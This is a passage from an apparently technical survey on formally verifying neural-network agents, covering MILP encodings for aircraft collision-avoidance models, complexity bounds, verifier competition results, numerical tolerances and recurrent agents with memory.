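h₁ = h − 60 + 60δ₁₁ − 60δ₁₂
h₂ = h + 60 + 60δ₂₁ − 60δ₂₂
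−100 ≤ h₁ ≤ 100
−100 ≤ h₂ ≤ 100.

The variables δ₁₁ and δ₁₂ stand for the intruder climbing or descending in reply to a climb, and δ₂₁ and δ₂₂ for the same replies to a descent. The compositional encoding produces four programs instead.

| Reply if the ownship climbs | Reply if it descends | h₁ | h₂ | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| climb | climb | 0 | 120 | infeasible |
| climb | descend | 0 | 0 | feasible |
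| descend | climb | −120 | 120 | infeasible |
| descend | descend | −120 | 0 | infeasible |

One program is feasible, so ⟪own⟫X safe is false. To check ⟦int⟧X safe, the verifier encodes ⟪int⟫X unsafe, in which the intruder must choose one action before the ownship responds. The program then has only one pair of binary variables, shared by the equations for h₁ and h₂. Only the first and last rows of the table remain, because in the other two the intruder's action depends on the ownship's. Both are infeasible, so ⟦int⟧X safe is true.

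The rules assume that an agent has the same number of actions in every state, called its action choice factor. A pilot who already complies has only one permitted acceleration, 0, but the model can list it twice to keep the number the same. The one-aircraft study instead adds dummy next states marked as invalid, and changes every proposition α in the property to "α and valid". As written, this works for "on some path" but not for "on all paths", because a dummy state, unlike a repeated action, would make AX α false even if α is true in every real next state.

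### How many programs

In VCAS[2] each pilot has two options and the environment has one, so m = n = 2 for either pilot. The program counts below are calculated from the published rules, not measured. Let N(k) be the number of programs the compositional encoding produces for k steps, with N(0) = 1.

To verify ⟪own⟫X^k safe, the verifier encodes ⟦own⟧X^k unsafe. For each of the ownship's two actions, it combines one of two replies with one of the N(k − 1) programs for the remaining steps, so

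N(k) = (2N(k − 1))².

To verify ⟦int⟧X^k safe, it encodes ⟪int⟫X^k unsafe. It chooses one of the intruder's two actions and then needs a program for the remaining steps after each of the ownship's two replies, so

N(k) = 2N(k − 1)².

| Steps | Programs for ⟪own⟫X^k safe | Programs for ⟦int⟧X^k safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 4 | 1,073,741,824 | 32,768 |

Over three seconds, a violation of ⟪own⟫X^3 safe contains 14 transitions, and the intruder has two possible replies at each, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 combinations. For ⟦int⟧X^3 safe, the intruder chooses once at the start, once in each of the two states that may follow and once in each of the four after that. These seven choices give 2^7 = 128 combinations. Each extra step roughly doubles the exponent and so roughly squares the number of programs.

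To refute a property, the verifier can stop at the first feasible program, and several processors can search in parallel. To prove a property, it has to show that every program is infeasible, which for ⟪own⟫X^4 safe would take a single processor about 12 days even at one millisecond per program. With a third option for each pilot, the number of programs would grow even faster, following N(k) = (3N(k − 1))³, which gives 27 programs for one step and 531,441 for two.

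The monolithic program grows much more slowly because it stores the alternatives side by side instead of expanding every combination of them. The following figures for three steps are also calculated from the rules, and they count a transition each time the constraints Cᵢⱼ appear.

| Property to verify | Compositional programs | Transitions in each | Transitions in the monolithic program |
|---|---|---|---|
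| AX^3 safe | 64 | 3 | 12 |
| ⟪own⟫X^3 safe | 16,384 | 14 | 28 |
| ⟦int⟧X^3 safe | 128 | 14 | 28 |
| EX^3 safe | 1 | 84 | 84 |

For AX^k safe, the monolithic program grows only linearly with k, because a violation is a single path. In Akintunde and colleagues' results for the one-aircraft model, it has 3,190 constraints for one step and 22,116 for six, an increase of about 3,785 per step. The compositional encoding splits the problem into 3^k programs, or 729 for six steps, but this barely reduces the size of each program in that model, where the largest has 21,198 constraints.

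Splitting helps mainly because each program contains fewer alternatives and can have tighter bounds. Suppose h starts between −32 and −28 in VCAS[2], "clear of conflict" permits accelerations of 3 and −3 ft/s², and the ownship's pilot accelerates upwards. One second later, h lies between −22 and −18 if the intruder also accelerates upwards, and between −25 and −21 if it accelerates downwards. A compositional program covers one of these four-foot bands. The monolithic program uses the same variables for both intruder actions, so their bounds have to cover seven feet, which may leave more nodes undecided. However, a solver can discard many combinations in the monolithic program at once if their shared first steps are impossible.

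Splitting every "or" into separate programs would create even more programs, because "safe" is itself an "or" (h may be above 100 or below −100). For ⟦own⟧X^3 unsafe, whose violations end in eight safe states, splitting would multiply the number of programs by 2^8 = 256. For this reason, Akintunde and colleagues leave alternatives between basic propositions to the solver in the one-aircraft study.

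### Correctness

Akintunde and colleagues prove that, with either encoding, the procedure is sound and complete for bATL*, meaning that it returns "false" if and only if the system violates the property. Their central lemma is that a formula is true in a state exactly when its program has a solution that assigns that state's values to the first set of variables. For a basic proposition, this holds because the constraints describe its label exactly. For a larger formula, it follows from the lemma for the smaller formulas inside it, because the rules for "and", "or" and the two ability operators copy their definitions.

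The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and exact constraints for every function in the model. When a function is discontinuous, as the choice of advisory is, the "if and only if" needs an exception for ties. If the program is infeasible, the property still holds, but a solution at a tie may not be a real violation.

### How hard the problem is

Verifying a neural interpreted system against bATL* is PSPACE-hard, so no encoding is likely to make every instance easy. Akintunde and colleagues derive this lower bound from the one-agent case, where they reduce from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example of such a formula is "for every p there is a q such that exactly one of p and q is true". The neural system sets one variable per step, and the environment branches into a state where the variable is true and one where it is false. AX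 then expresses "for every" and EX expresses "there is". Once all the variables have values, a ReLU network evaluates the rest of the formula. The example becomes AX EX satisfied, which bATL* can also express.

The published upper bound is coNEXPTIME, which means that an algorithm that guesses correctly can detect any violation in at most exponential time. This bound comes from the monolithic encoding. The program can be exponentially large, because the number of states can multiply at each step and the number of joint actions multiplies with each agent. But once the algorithm has guessed the right values for the binary variables, only a linear program remains, which it can solve in time polynomial in that program's size.

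For a single neural agent, bounded safety is only coNP-complete. Akintunde and colleagues point out that a violation consists of a starting state and one path, and that if a MILP has a solution, it has one whose numbers can be written in polynomial space. The problem is coNP-hard even for a single step, because of the network itself.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found and corrected flaws in both halves of the original proof that checking one ReLU network is NP-complete. It also identified the number of ReLU nodes as the source of the difficulty, which is consistent with the benefit of using bounds to fix nodes. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), directly proved a polynomial bound that the original argument had not. It also showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one layer and one output, and stays in NP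 for any piecewise-linear activation function.

For several agents, the two bounds differ because a similar question about the length of numbers is unresolved. Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether, whenever some starting state violates a property, a starting state with polynomially many digits also violates it. If so, verification against bATL* is PSPACE-complete, and bounded safety is coNP-complete for any number of agents. Their 2023 summary of the work gives the same two bounds, and no later publication appears to have closed the gap.

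The compositional encoding can be used to show that bounded safety is in coNP. Guessing the joint action at each of the k steps selects one program with only k transitions. That program has polynomial size regardless of the number of agents, so if it is feasible, it has a solution with short numbers.

A longer argument, also missing from the published papers, appears to close the gap for the whole of bATL*. Given a starting state that violates the property, we can follow every possible sequence of joint actions from it and record, along each sequence, which nodes are active, which advisory has the highest score and which propositions are true. Any other starting state with the same record also violates the property. Each entry amounts to a linear inequality in the starting coordinates. Because an entry depends on only one sequence of at most k steps, the numbers in its inequality have polynomially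 many digits.

There may be exponentially many such inequalities, but their number does not make the solution longer. If the set of starting states is bounded, the inequalities enclose a region with corners. Each corner is determined by only as many equations as there are coordinates, so it has polynomially many digits. Strict inequalities may exclude the corners, but the average of suitably chosen corners then lies in the region and is still short. A program can try these short starting states one at a time and explore the action sequences from each, keeping only the current sequence in memory. This takes polynomial memory, though still exponential time, so the problem is PSPACE-complete.

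Results on finite systems support the same conclusion. Once bATL* formulas are split into single steps, they use the same kind of operator as Coalition Logic, which expresses what groups can achieve in one step. For finite systems with short descriptions, He and colleagues list checking Coalition Logic as a PSPACE problem under the objective reading, and prove that it is P^NEXP-complete under the subjective reading, even for a single step.

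## Running the check: times, size limits and numerical error

Complexity results describe the worst case. The time a particular check takes depends on the networks, the starting states, the number of steps and how tightly the tool can bound each variable. So far, only experiments have shown the practical limits.

### One aircraft, up to six seconds

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues compared the two encodings on the one-aircraft model. Their tool, NANESVerify, generates the MILPs and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Each of the nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 nodes, and the pilot chooses from three accelerations each second. The intruder flies level and starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. They checked the property AX^k safe for k from 1 to 6, which means that after k seconds the aircraft are more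 than 100 feet apart vertically, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses. Each check ran on a desktop computer with a two-hour limit.

The ownship stays safe for all six seconds at an initial speed of 19.5 ft/s, but can be unsafe for four of them at 28.5 ft/s. The equations of motion give the results for the speeds in between. If the system advises a climb every second, the worst flight starts 129 feet above the intruder and uses the weakest permitted acceleration, g/4. That flight is unsafe at second 3 from 22.5 ft/s, at seconds 2 to 4 from 25.5 ft/s and at seconds 2 to 5 from 28.5 ft/s. By this calculation, the property fails in 8 of the 24 combinations of initial speed and second.

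The table gives the times in seconds for the slowest and fastest descents. The compositional times are for eight programs running at once.

| k | 19.5 ft/s | Compositional | Monolithic | 28.5 ft/s | Compositional | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.6 | 0.04 | safe | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 2 | safe | 2.9 | 4.4 | unsafe | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | safe | 10.7 | 23 | unsafe | 1.8 | 14 |
| 4 | safe | 40 | over 7,200 | unsafe | 2.6 | 30 |
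| 5 | safe | 146 | over 7,200 | unsafe | 3.8 | 751 |
| 6 | safe | 797 | over 7,200 | safe | 569 | over 7,200 |

The compositional encoding finished every check, and the slowest took 797 seconds. The monolithic encoding ran out of time in nine cases: two at four seconds of flight, three at five and all four at six. In the last two rows, the time rises from 3.8 to 569 seconds because proving that there is no violation takes longer than finding one. At five seconds of flight, the tool could stop at the first feasible program, but at six it had to rule out all 729.

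Running eight programs at once cut the longest check from 2,174 seconds to 797. When violations existed, running one program at a time was slightly faster, because the first program in the queue usually contained a violation.

### Tighter bounds and a frozen lake

In 2022 the Imperial group repeated the experiment with an improved tool, and the ranking reversed. For a descent of 19.5 ft/s and five seconds of flight, the monolithic check took 0.16 seconds instead of more than two hours. The computer and the version of Gurobi were slightly newer, but most of the gain probably came from better bounds. If the bounds show that the previous advisory must have been "clear of conflict", the tool includes only that advisory's network, not the other eight. If they also determine the new advisory, they narrow the range of accelerations, which tightens the bounds for the next second.

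The group could then look ten seconds ahead. At 19.5 ft/s, this took half a second with the monolithic encoding and about 170 seconds with the compositional encoding, because the latter had to go through 59,049 programs, although the tool could discard most of them from their bounds without calling the solver.

Some cases remained slow. The monolithic check of a ten-second period took 2.7 seconds at 37.5 ft/s but 1,302 seconds at 39.5 ft/s, and at 43.5 ft/s neither encoding finished within an hour. The group says that starts around 39 to 40.5 ft/s were difficult probably because they are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starts.

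A second test in 2022 favoured the compositional encoding. An agent crosses a frozen lake of three by three tiles, from the top left corner to the bottom right, with holes in the other two corners. It chooses a direction, but it may slide to the left or right of that direction instead. The group trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 nodes by rewarding it for reaching the goal. They then checked two properties: that the agent avoids the holes for k steps, and that it both avoids them and is on the goal at step k.

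The first property held for every k up to 10 because the network had learned to move the agent directly away from an adjacent hole, which is the only choice that cannot end in the hole. The second property failed for every k because no policy can guarantee that the agent ever leaves the first tile. Whichever direction it chooses there, one of the three possible moves runs into the edge of the lake and leaves it where it was.

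Proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the monolithic encoding and 10 seconds with the compositional one. The monolithic encoding did not finish for nine or ten steps, while the compositional one took 111 seconds for ten. The difference arises because the model represents position as nine numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. After one slippery step from the centre, the agent may be on any of three tiles. The monolithic program bounds each number separately, so the numbers for those three tiles can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the bounds allow an agent that is on all three tiles at once or on none. The bounds become even looser when they pass through the network at the next step. A compositional program fixes every slip in advance, so the agent's tile at each step and the value of every node are known exactly.

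### Two pilots

Later in 2020, before these improvements, Akintunde and colleagues built VENMAS, the tool for neural interpreted systems. They tested it on VCAS[2], with a limit of one hour per check. The table shows the times in seconds for ⟪own⟫X^k safe, first with the parallel compositional encoding and then with the monolithic encoding. A dash means that the check did not finish.

| k | h around −30 | h around 10 | h around 50 | h around 90 |
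|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.39 / 0.08 | 0.34 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.67 / 0.53 | 4.07 / 4.17 | 13.6 / 0.16 | 13.9 / 0.16 |
| 3 | 104 / 303 | – / 994 | – / 0.67 | – / 0.85 |
| 4 | – / – | – / – | – / 3.20 | – / 3.40 |
| 5 | – / – | – / – | – / 9.63 | – / 9.22 |

The compositional encoding never finished for more than three seconds of flight, and at three seconds it finished from only one of the four bands. For ⟦int⟧X^3 safe it finished from all four, with running times of 55 to 565 seconds. This fits the number of programs, which is 128 for ⟦int⟧X^3 safe and 16,384 for the other formula. The monolithic encoding reached five seconds of flight, but only from the bands around 50 and 90.

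Some of the answers follow from simple arithmetic. No acceleration in the model exceeds 11.7 ft/s², so over two seconds the pilots can change the relative altitude by at most 46.8 feet compared with flying on at their initial climb rates. Aircraft starting from the bands around −30 and 10 are therefore still less than 80 feet apart after two seconds, so both formulas are false for k = 1 and k = 2, whatever the networks advise. The same reasoning shows that both are false after one second from the band around 50.

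Akintunde and colleagues believe that the compositional encoding did better from −30 and 10 because a single feasible program was enough to refute the property. They suggest that from 50 and 90 the solver had to prove infeasibility, which was quicker for one program with tight bounds than for many. Their times only partly support this, since only the monolithic encoding produced a result for ⟪own⟫X^3 safe from the band around 10. They leave open which encoding is better in general.

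These are the limits as of 2020 and 2022. Hosseini and colleagues have since turned to agents with memory, in test environments such as Lunar Lander and Simple Spread.

### What makes a check slow

Most of the computation comes from ReLU nodes whose bounds don't determine whether they are active or inactive. The number of these nodes tends to grow with each step, because the program has to evaluate the networks over a wider range of situations.

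In the one-aircraft model, a pilot who is told to climb chooses between g/4 and g/3, which differ by 2.68 ft/s². After k seconds, two flights from the same start can differ in altitude by up to 2.68 × k²/2 feet. Adding the four-foot starting band gives an altitude range of about 5 feet after one second, 52 after six and 138 after ten. A monolithic program has to bound the networks over this whole range, while the range in a compositional program stays at four feet as long as the advisories don't change within the band.

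A wide range also grows wider once it contains altitudes at which the network would issue different advisories, because the program then has to allow for the accelerations of each advisory and, in the following second, for a different network for each. This probably explains why some running times jump so suddenly. In VCAS[2], looking three seconds ahead instead of two makes the monolithic check about four times slower from the band around 50, and about 570 times slower from the band around −30.

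Branching adds to the cost by multiplying either the number of programs or the number of copies of the networks inside one program.

### Choosing an encoding, a starting set and a depth

An engineer should run a few thousand simulations before calling a solver. A single unsafe flight refutes a property of the form AX^k safe, and finding one takes almost no computing time. Refuting an ability property requires a tree of flights, but when each pilot has two actions, a program can work through all the choices from a single starting state in a fraction of a second.

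If simulation finds nothing, the monolithic encoding with the tightest available bounds is the better first choice for systems like VerticalCAS, where states vary continuously and the bounds stay narrow. The compositional encoding suits systems that jump between separate states, such as the frozen lake. Since both check the same property, it is also reasonable to run both at once and use the first result. If both finish with different results, one of them has a bug or a numerical error.

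The depth k should increase one step at a time, because AX^k safe concerns only the moment after k seconds. The ownship that descends at 22.5 ft/s is unsafe at second 3 but safe at seconds 4, 5 and 6, so an engineer who checked only k = 6 would miss the fault. The earlier checks take little time compared with the last one.

Starting sets should be narrow. If a check runs out of time, the engineer can split the starting set in two and check each half separately. The property holds for the whole set exactly when it holds for both halves, and each half usually has fewer undecided nodes. Splitting helps least near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where at least one piece is always difficult to check.

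Checking a narrow set covers only a small share of the possible states. VCAS[2] allows relative altitudes from −3,000 to 3,000 feet, a range that contains 1,500 four-foot bands. Checking all of them would still cover only one pair of climb rates, one value of τ and one pair of previous advisories. The published checks are therefore better evidence that the method works than that VerticalCAS is safe.

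### Verifiers for single networks

Tools that verify one network at a time are now run on networks much larger than those in VCAS[2]. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest, with 3,618 tasks. Each VCAS[2] network has 13,059 parameters (weights and constants), about as many as each of the contest's ACAS Xu networks, for which the organisers allow less than two minutes per task on average. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters.

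The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on linear bounds, which it computes on graphics processors. If a node's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies on or below the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. In the two-node network that computes the absolute value of x, for x between −1 and 1, these lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). They add up to 1, so the output is at most 1, which is tighter than the earlier bound of 2, which used a constant for each node.

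When the lines are too loose to prove a property, the tool splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a node is active and one where it is inactive, and computes new bounds for each. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also combines its bounds with a mixed-integer program like those in the aircraft studies.

Some of this applies directly to closed loops. Better bounds fix more nodes with any encoding. Closed loops like VCAS[2] also have few inputs, so it is practical to split the input range instead of the nodes, which several of the competing tools can do. Botoeva, who worked on both NANESVerify and VENMAS, entered the 2026 contest with Bright, a verifier that uses graphics processors to compute bounds and can pass parts of the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

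The contest's specification language is also now better suited to closed loops, which apply a network repeatedly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version could not express properties that involve several applications of a network, but the version released in 2026 can. Once we fix the pilots' choices and the sequence of advisories, a few seconds of flight in VCAS[2] involve only ReLU networks and linear constraints, so a single query could describe them.

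Other features of closed loops limit the gain. Many tasks for single networks concern a small region around one input, such as an image with a little noise, where the bounds can fix many of the nodes. In a closed loop, loose bounds at one step widen the range of inputs at the next, so the errors accumulate. Checking a question about ability, such as ⟪own⟫X^3 safe, would still require up to 16,384 queries, before counting the different sequences of advisories.

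Two of the other entrants, CORA and NNV, also analyse closed loops. They compute sets that contain every state the system can reach. Like the cells that Julian and Kochenderfer marked for VerticalCAS, these sets can be used to prove that a system is safe, but not that an agent can bring about a given outcome.

### Language-model agents

None of these methods handles networks close to the size of the language models that now act as agents. The largest models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, more than 70 million times as many as a VCAS[2] network. Language models use the transformer architecture, and the transformers in one of the contest's image-recognition benchmarks have at most 76,000 parameters.

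Transformers present other obstacles besides size. They contain operations that are not piecewise-linear, so the exact translation into a MILP does not apply to them. Their input is text, so the set of possible starting states cannot be usefully described as a range of numbers. A requirement such as "the agent does not mislead the user" is also not a linear inequality over the state.

Developers of these agents rely on testing, experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour, monitoring while the agent works, and limits on what it may do. Tests and monitoring can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none, for the same reason that simulated flights cannot. Ordinary programs enforce the limits, however, so a verifier can treat the language model as an agent that may take any permitted action at any time, and prove that no sequence of such actions leads to, say, the deletion of a database.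 The proof needs no information about the network, but it covers only what the permissions rule out.

### Rounding and tolerances

The proof that the encodings are sound and complete assumes exact arithmetic, but NANESVerify and VENMAS both store real numbers in 64 bits, and Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶.

This tolerance alone cannot invalidate a proof. Relaxing a constraint can only add solutions, so if the relaxed program is infeasible, the exact one is too. But the tolerance can produce false violations, and one published violation seems to contain a small error of this sort. For the ownship that starts at −22.5 ft/s, Akintunde and colleagues report a flight that ends with the intruder 97.719 feet below. With the advisories and acceleration they give, the smallest possible distance is 129 − 67.5 + 36.225 = 97.725 feet, as in the 2022 results.

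The difference of 0.006 feet doesn't matter here because both values are well below 100, but it is thousands of times larger than the tolerance. The large constants in the big-M method may be the cause. If the solver accepts δ = 0.000001 in place of 0 and u is 3,000, the constraint r ≤ uδ allows an inactive node to output 0.003. An engineer can catch such errors by replaying the violation in the original program.

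A false proof is more dangerous, because there is no counterexample to replay. It can arise if rounding makes a bound slightly too tight, so that the program excludes a real flight, or if the verifier and the deployed program add the same numbers in a different order. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order gives 0, while adding the 1 last gives 1. A network with ordinary weights is unlikely to be so sensitive, but someone could deliberately build a network that is. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues warn in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) that rounding errors could be exploited to undermine a verifier's soundness, and that even the best verifiers may contain ordinary bugs.

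Such errors are hard to detect, as the competition shows. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A tool that gives a false proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a violation.

Earlier rounds also accepted violations that missed the specification by a small amount. As Ladner and colleagues point out, this meant that one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed reference program computes the output. If the output misses the specification by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. The reference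 program also rounds, so results in borderline cases are reproducible but may still be wrong.

The entrants' own descriptions of their tools give further reasons for caution. A late bug made Agate return invalid violations. SobolBox reports some properties as proved after only sampling the network, which its developer describes as unsound. An AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up, over two months. Vibecheck's high rank shows that such code can perform well, but doesn't prove that the code is correct.

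### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable remedy is for the verifier to output its reasoning, so that a small, separate program can check it. The user then has to trust only the checker. A violation is easy to check, because the checker only has to run the network on the input that causes it. To prove that no violation exists, the verifier has to supply a certificate.

When a program has only linear constraints, the certificate is a list of multipliers. For example, the one-dimensional agent is safe below 0.1 and above 1.9, so a violation requires both 0.1 ≤ x − 1 (going left fails) and x + 1 ≤ 1.9 (going right fails). Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives x + 1.1 ≤ x + 0.9, which is impossible. The certificate is the multipliers 1 and 1, and a checker can confirm it with one addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints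 contradict each other. The checker can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors.

With ReLU nodes, the certificate becomes a tree. Each branching point splits on whether one ReLU node is active or inactive, and each branch ends in a list of multipliers. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that the multipliers on every branch yield a contradiction.

These trees can become extremely large, partly because verifiers record many intermediate facts that they never use. For example, a verifier may record that if the output of a ReLU node is at most 5, then so is its input. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the facts it depends on and delete the others. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut the time to check them by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

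The aircraft studies produced no such certificates and relied on Gurobi to handle numerical problems. For a closed loop, the compositional encoding would need one tree per program, and the checker would also have to confirm that the list of programs is complete. Even then, the certificate would not show that the constraints describe the aircraft and the formula correctly.

Engineers could close part of this gap with a theorem prover, which checks mathematical proofs line by line. They could use it to prove that the translation from formula to constraints is correct and that the checker accepts only valid certificates. This requires specifications to have exactly the same meaning in the prover and the verifier. The competition's new specification language makes this easier because it has a formal grammar and strict types, while specifications in the old language were interpreted slightly differently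 by each tool.

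## Agents with memory and properties without a time limit

The aircraft networks compute an advisory from the current situation and the previous advisory, and use nothing else from the past. Other agents need more. A controller that balances a pole on a cart, for example, may have a sensor for the pole's angle but none for its speed, and a single angle does not show whether the pole is falling or coming back up. A recurrent neural network can take earlier angles into account because it carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In the simplest kind, the hidden state h at step t is

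hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + V·oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation and W and V are fixed tables of weights. A further layer computes the action from hₜ.

Memory makes verification harder because an agent can respond to the same observation with different actions, depending on its hidden state. A verifier has to determine which hidden states can occur in which situations. If it omits a possible combination, its proof may be wrong, and if it includes an impossible one, it may report faults that cannot happen. The hidden state can also be much larger than the observation. One lunar lander controller discussed below receives five numbers as its observation and stores 64 in its hidden state.

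### From unrolling to recursion

In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues handled memory by "unrolling" the recurrent network. To compute the action after n observations, they stack n copies of the recurrent layer, and each copy passes its output to the next as the hidden state. The resulting feed-forward network takes all n observations at once and gives exactly the same action as the recurrent one, and the existing MILP encoding applies to it.

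Later observations have to wait while the first copies process the earlier ones. In one version, the network multiplies every observation by V at the start and passes on the results. In the other, it passes on the raw observations and multiplies each one when its turn comes. The test case was a pendulum controller that observes two numbers and has 16 hidden nodes, so a waiting observation takes up 16 nodes in the first version and two in the second. For eight steps, the first version's program had 11,130 variables and took Gurobi 240 to 693 seconds, while the second's had 4,970 and took about 0.7 seconds. In both versions, the nodes that hold waiting observations must not apply a ReLU, which would turn negative numbers into 0.

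The check found a fault in the controller. When the pendulum started upright and at rest, the controller pushed in the same direction three times in a row, which left the pendulum leaning 0.046 radians to the left and still falling.

Unrolling repeats a lot of work because, at every step, the verifier adds a new unrolled network that recomputes the memory from the first observation. A five-step program therefore contains 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 copies of the recurrent layer. The published variable counts, which include the observations waiting to be processed, grow with the cube of the number of steps.

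In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) removed the repetition by making the hidden state a set of variables in the program. Each step then needs only one new copy of the network, which takes the new observation and the previous hidden state as inputs, so five steps need five copies. Their method also allows several recurrent layers and an environment that can respond to an action in more than one way. The paper is a three-page summary without experiments, but Hosseini and colleagues later measured the method's speed when they extended it to several agents.

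### The model for several agents

Hosseini and colleagues call their model a memoryful neural multi-agent system. It consists of

- an environment whose state x is a list of real numbers,
- an observation function oᵢ for each agent i, which computes what the agent observes in state x,
- a recurrent function rᵢ for each agent i, which takes the observation and the hidden state and returns an action and the next hidden state,
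- a transition relation τ, which takes x and all the agents' actions and returns the set of possible next states,
- a set of initial environment states and a set of initial hidden states.

Linear constraints, combined with "and" and "or", must describe all of these. The set that τ returns may be infinite, so a gust of wind can have any strength within a range. In a NANES, the environment has only finitely many responses to each action.

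The properties are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describe a single run. The system satisfies a formula if every run from an initial state does. Besides X^k, G ("always") and F ("at some point"), LTL has two operators that combine two formulas. ψ U φ means that φ becomes true at some point and ψ holds until then. ψ R φ means that φ holds up to and including the first moment when ψ is true, or forever if ψ is never true. Operators can be nested. If p means "the agent is at a landmark", F G p means that the agent eventually stays at a landmark for good, and G F p means that it keeps coming back to one.

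Hosseini and colleagues say that to check bounded formulas, a verifier only needs to be able to check inequalities at a single step. This is true of formulas joined by "and", which can be checked one at a time, but not of formulas joined by "or". If x starts at either 0 or 1 and never changes, every run satisfies "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1", but neither inequality holds on every run. To prove that every run reaches a target within k steps, a verifier therefore has to put the conditions for missing the target at each of the k steps into one program and show that no run satisfies them all.

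### Policies instead of abilities

The networks in this model determine every action, so only the initial state and the environment's responses can vary. A formula such as F safe therefore describes what these particular networks will do. LTL has no operator like ⟪Γ⟫ to express what the agents could bring about. Hosseini and colleagues name alternating-time temporal logic as a possible extension.

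A proof about a fixed policy can still establish an ability, just as a proof about a fixed rule for the ownship's pilot can. An engineer could train a recurrent policy for the ownship, model the intruder's pilot as an unpredictable part of the environment, and prove X^3 safe. If the intruder is instead a second trained network, the proof holds only against that network, and the engineer has to repeat it whenever someone retrains the intruder.

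### Pushing bounds forward in time

The faster of the two methods for bounded properties starts with a lower and an upper bound for every variable, including the hidden states. It computes bounds for the next step from these, then for the step after that, and so on. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with a small recurrent network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1 at every step:

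y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

The question is whether z can exceed 2. Since y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The method proves z ≤ 2 for the second step but returns "unknown" for the third.

In fact z is always 0, because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. It equals −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. The bounds are too loose because they treat y₁ and y₂ as independent, and the memory carries the error into every later step. With tighter bounds, the error grows more slowly but still grows. With straight-line bounds like those α,β-CROWN uses, the bound on z grows by 0.5 per step, so the method proves z ≤ 2 only through the fourth step.

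The last line of the published algorithm contains a mistake. To check an inequality c·x ≤ d, where c is a list of coefficients, the algorithm tests only the point where every variable is at its lower bound and the point where every variable is at its upper bound. For x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5, with both variables between 0 and 1, the difference is 0 at both of these points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The algorithm therefore reports the inequality as proved, even though the difference is 1 at (1, 0).

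The two points are enough only if all the coefficients have the same sign. Using the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each variable with a negative one fixes the mistake. In the example this gives 1 − 0 = 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the answer is correctly "unknown". The mistake matters particularly for multi-agent systems because the gap between two agents is a difference of two variables. It does not affect the published experiments, where bounds alone settled only questions about one variable, the lander's angle.

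### The exact program

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier builds the recursive MILP. It starts with the constraints on the initial states. For each step, it then adds variables for the new environment state and hidden states, along with constraints that link them to the previous ones. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps. The MILP excludes hidden states that cannot occur, because every hidden state in a solution has to result from an actual run.

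The bounds are still useful here because they remove binary variables from the big-M encoding. Three steps of the small network contain nine ReLU nodes. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is always active, and three of the nine binary variables disappear. Solving the remaining program shows that z is at most 0 after three steps, which the bounds alone could not establish.

### Three routes to properties without a time limit

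No algorithm can decide every LTL property of systems whose agents have memory. Hosseini and colleagues derive this from the fact that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. They also reject the earlier proof for agents without memory, because a ReLU network cannot compute a discontinuous function. But the network in that proof only has to be correct on the inputs that occur, so the earlier result still holds.

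There are three partial methods, each of which can settle some properties and may return "unknown" for others.

| Property | Methods that can prove it | Methods that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| F φ | bounded runs | repeating runs, invariants |
| G φ | invariants | bounded runs |
| ψ U φ | bounded runs | bounded runs, repeating runs, invariants |
| ψ R φ | bounded runs, invariants | bounded runs |

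Bounded verification checks the first k steps of runs exactly. It proves F φ if every run reaches φ within k steps, and refutes G φ if some run violates φ within k steps. It cannot prove G φ, because a violation might come later, or refute F φ, because φ might still become true.

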